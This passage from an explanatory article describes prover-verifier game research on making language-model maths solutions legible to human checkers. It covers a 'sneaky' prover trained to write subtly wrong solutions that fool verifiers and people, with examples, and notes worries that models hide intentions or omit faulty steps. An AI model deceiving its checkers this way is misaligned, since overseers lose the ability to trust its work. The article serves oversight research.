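The diagram shows which numbers go into each operation, so a reader can check the operations one by one. That could explain why it helped people find errors when highlights alone did not. But 450 of the researchers' 500 solutions contained a mistake, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how often people would reject correct solutions. The researchers also planted and marked the mistakes before converting the solutions into other formats, which kept the mistakes in place. A model that redrew its own solution as a diagram might leave out the faulty step or make it look sound.

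### How training for correct answers can make them unreadable

In all of these trials, people designed the format. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, then tested whether people also found them easier to check. The work, done at OpenAI and reported in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used models from the GPT-4 family and a collection of school maths problems.

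The researchers first trained a model only on whether its final answer was correct. Accuracy rose, but the model began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. This could happen because the reward did not depend on whether the working was readable.

### Completeness and soundness

In the alternative, a model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. The aim is for the pair to have two properties. Let $h(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, let $s(x)$ be a solution from any other prover of the same kind, and let $v$ be 1 if the verifier accepts a solution and 0 if it rejects it. For every problem:

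$$\text{Completeness: } h(x) \text{ is correct and } v(x, h(x)) = 1$$

$$\text{Soundness: if } s(x) \text{ is incorrect, then } v(x, s(x)) = 0$$

A verifier should accept the prover's correct solutions and be sound, meaning that a model similar to the prover can't fool it when trying to deceive it. It needs both properties, because a verifier could accept every correct solution by accepting everything, or be sound but useless by rejecting everything.

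Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game between the models reaches a certain equilibrium. In this game, the verifier commits to a way of judging and the prover responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, but real networks can't. In practice, the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right, and a verifier that usually accepted the prover's correct solutions and was hard to fool with a limited set of attacks.

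### The training rounds

Each round starts with a fresh copy of both models and has four steps:

1. Collect solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Train the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier. Half of the time its instructions put it in a "helpful" role, where it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. Otherwise it is in a "sneaky" role, where it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
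4. Stop when the sneaky solutions convince the verifier as well as the correct helpful ones do, and add the new solutions to the data for the next round.

The verifier changes from round to round, unlike the fixed reward model in RLHF. Tricks that fooled one verifier go into the next one's training data, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. Its early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single small flaw. In one late example, the task was to buy paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, with each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to buying four gallons instead of three.

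The researchers trained separate attackers against the verifiers and found that later verifiers generally took more training to fool. When the verifier was pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attacker after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

### A reward that puts convincingness first

One might expect the helpful prover's reward to depend first on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues got better results from a reward that depends first on whether the solution convinces the verifier. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. Let $V'$ be a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score of the batch. The reward is then

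$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't fit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution fits the helpful role and a wrong one fits the sneaky role. Suppose four solutions score 3, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.5.

| Solution | $V'$ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
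|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row earns less than the wrong but fairly convincing one in the second, so the prover can't get a good reward just by being right.

The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first. Solutions that didn't fit the role got a fixed penalty, and the rest got the verifier's score. Training went less well with this reward. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, which would let a verifier learn to recognise the sneaky style instead of checking the maths.

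To measure this, they trained a very small model to classify solutions by the role that had produced them. With convincingness first, its accuracy was almost perfect after the first round but barely above chance by the last. With correctness first, the two roles remained easy to tell apart. The same problem could affect any verifier or critic trained on deliberately flawed examples with a recognisable style.

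### Why the verifier's size matters

The training worked only when the verifier was much smaller than the prover but not too small, where size means the amount of computing used in pretraining.

| Verifier's size compared with the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Increasing accuracy for the helpful prover, and a sneaky prover that needed longer to fool the verifier |
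| Equal | Accurate provers, but poor legibility and a verifier that didn't become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to write padding such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels." Its solution to a problem about a father's age ended with a total of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check even clearly written solutions, so it can't reward clarity.

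They offer a different explanation for the results with the equal-sized verifier. A sneaky prover that closely resembles its verifier can more easily predict and exploit the verifier's mistakes. A capable verifier may also follow steps that a person can't, so training against it may do little to make the prover's writing clearer. The researchers didn't tune the settings for every size, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with better settings.

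### The trial with 75 people

In the main human trial, OpenAI asked 75 contractors, whom it calls trainers, to judge solutions from a prover trained with a verifier a thousandth of its size. For comparison, they also judged solutions from the original model and from two stages of the correctness-only training.

Each contractor had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. Half of the solutions each contractor saw were correct. To limit practice and fatigue, nobody worked for more than four hours. The contractors were paid for completing the task, regardless of their accuracy, and didn't learn whether their verdicts were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors whose accuracy was no better than chance.

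Training the model only for correctness made the contractors slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems that the model itself often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did on less optimised solutions.

Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, until they did about as well as with the original model's solutions. The training let the model improve at maths without the loss of legibility that correctness-only training caused, but it didn't make solutions easier to judge than they had been at the start.

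The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy over the original model as the correctness-only model did, according to OpenAI.

Two features of the trial may have exaggerated the harm from correctness-only training. The solutions it produced were longer, so people given 45 seconds may have done worse because they couldn't finish reading. The researchers also classed solutions as correct or wrong by the final answer, but told contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who followed those instructions and rejected a garbled argument with the right final answer would apparently have counted as mistaken.

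The researchers also left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. The results are therefore for problems of medium difficulty for the model.

### What happened with the sneaky solutions

The main trial tested only the helpful prover, so the evidence on whether people can spot the sneaky prover's mistakes comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had at most one minute per solution. Their accuracy was comparatively high at first but fell in later rounds, while the verifiers became harder to fool.

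Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed. People saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. Practice would normally improve accuracy, so it can't easily explain the fall, but fatigue could.

If the fall is real, the method only partly achieved its aim for people. They could judge a cooperative model's solutions well, but the same training also produced a model that was better at deceiving them. Developers would deploy only the helpful role, although both roles are the same network with different instructions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky role to create flawed solutions for training critics, a job that contractors did for CriticGPT.

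In a version without roles, the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, much as a model in RLHF is rewarded only for scoring well with its reward model. The verifier again became somewhat harder to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison comes from the same pilot, so it is weak evidence that the two roles are necessary.

### The legibility tax

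Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legible model's accuracy in this experiment at about 60% and the correctness-only model's at about 80%, a legibility tax of about 20 points. If the legible model achieved half of the correctness-only model's gain, the original model must have scored about 40%.

Whether easier checking is worth the loss of accuracy depends on what the judgements are for. Suppose that people misjudge 30% of the accurate model's solutions and 15% of the legible model's, and that these rates are the same for correct and wrong solutions. The rates are invented, but their two-to-one ratio is close to what OpenAI reports.

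| Out of 100 solutions | Correctness-only model | Legible model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 60 |
| Correct and accepted | 56 | 51 |
| Wrong and accepted | 6 | 6 |
| $J$ | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A user who only wants solutions would do better with the less legible but more accurate model, because she would accept more correct solutions from it and no more incorrect ones. But a developer who trains a model on people's verdicts would get a much stronger signal from the legible model. The less legible model's advantage for users would shrink if its solutions became even harder to judge.

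Part of the loss of accuracy may come from how Kirchner and colleagues trained their model, which had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Step-by-step reasoning helps a model find the right answer, so restricting how it reasons can lower its accuracy. The researchers therefore suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a readable proof. They also worried that pressure on a model's reasoning could encourage it to hide its intentions.

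### A separate translator

Kim and Lee tried this idea in February 2026. They first trained a model, the solver, only for correct answers, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working so that a small verifier can check it. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In the sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier learns over several rounds to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

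This required changing the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues' definition requires every solution to be correct, so it combines being correct with being checkable. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept every correct solution. They prove that, at the equilibrium of their game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier satisfies both soundness and this weaker form of completeness.

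When a translation scores above average with the verifier, the translator gets a positive reward if the solver was correct and a negative reward if the solver was wrong. This is meant to keep the translator from making wrong answers look right.

The solver and the translator were both based on Llama-2-7B and the verifier on Qwen2-1.5B. After training, the models' accuracy on 1,024 new school maths problems was as follows:

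| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original method | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the design makes this nearly automatic because the translator is rewarded for copying the solver's final answer. It did so 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check, but they report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

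One of their examples shows why a shorter solution may not be clearer. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation had steps for 42 and 126, then gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translation had the same two steps but gave 126 as the answer. A reader has to supply the missing step to tell which is right. This is only one example, but it suggests that a solution that satisfies a small verifier may leave out steps a person needs.

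The comparison with the original method is also uncertain. Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a different penalty for the verifier, and they stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their tax was about 35 points, compared with 20 in the original. The translator also has an advantage over the ordinary prover, because the solver has already worked through the problem before the translator starts writing. Kim and Lee suggest letting the ordinary prover reason privately before it writes its proof. If that removed most of the tax, a separate translator might be unnecessary.

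A translator can be faithful without describing how the solver reached its answer, since faithfulness here means only that the final answers match. This matters more when the reader wants to know whether the solver's method can be trusted on other problems than when she wants to verify the answer, for which a valid proof is enough, whoever found it.

### Beyond school mathematics

No later study appears to have repeated the human trial in another subject. Kim and Lee's reproduction of the training also used school maths and had no human judges. School maths is a favourable case, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, because the problems are fairly easy and the solutions follow a standard form. A contractor may also be able to work out the answer herself and compare, which she couldn't do with a problem beyond her ability. Some judgements are also hard to justify in words, and the researchers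 give the example of recognising a face.

The 45-second limit was a way to make easy problems hard for the judges. But people who run out of time make different mistakes from people who lack expertise. Clearer writing helps a rushed judge read faster, but even very clear writing may not be enough for a judge who doesn't understand the subject. Nobody has tested whether prover-verifier training would help people who spend much longer on each answer, as the CriticGPT reviewers did.

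The method also needs ground truth to train the verifier, which learns from solutions marked as correct or wrong, and to reward the prover, whose role determines whether its solution should be correct or wrong. If a developer used labellers' verdicts instead, the verifier would learn to accept wrong solutions that persuaded the labellers, and the helpful prover would earn reward for writing them.

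Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on many subjects with known answers would stay legible on questions without known answers. They trained on a single dataset, so they couldn't test this.
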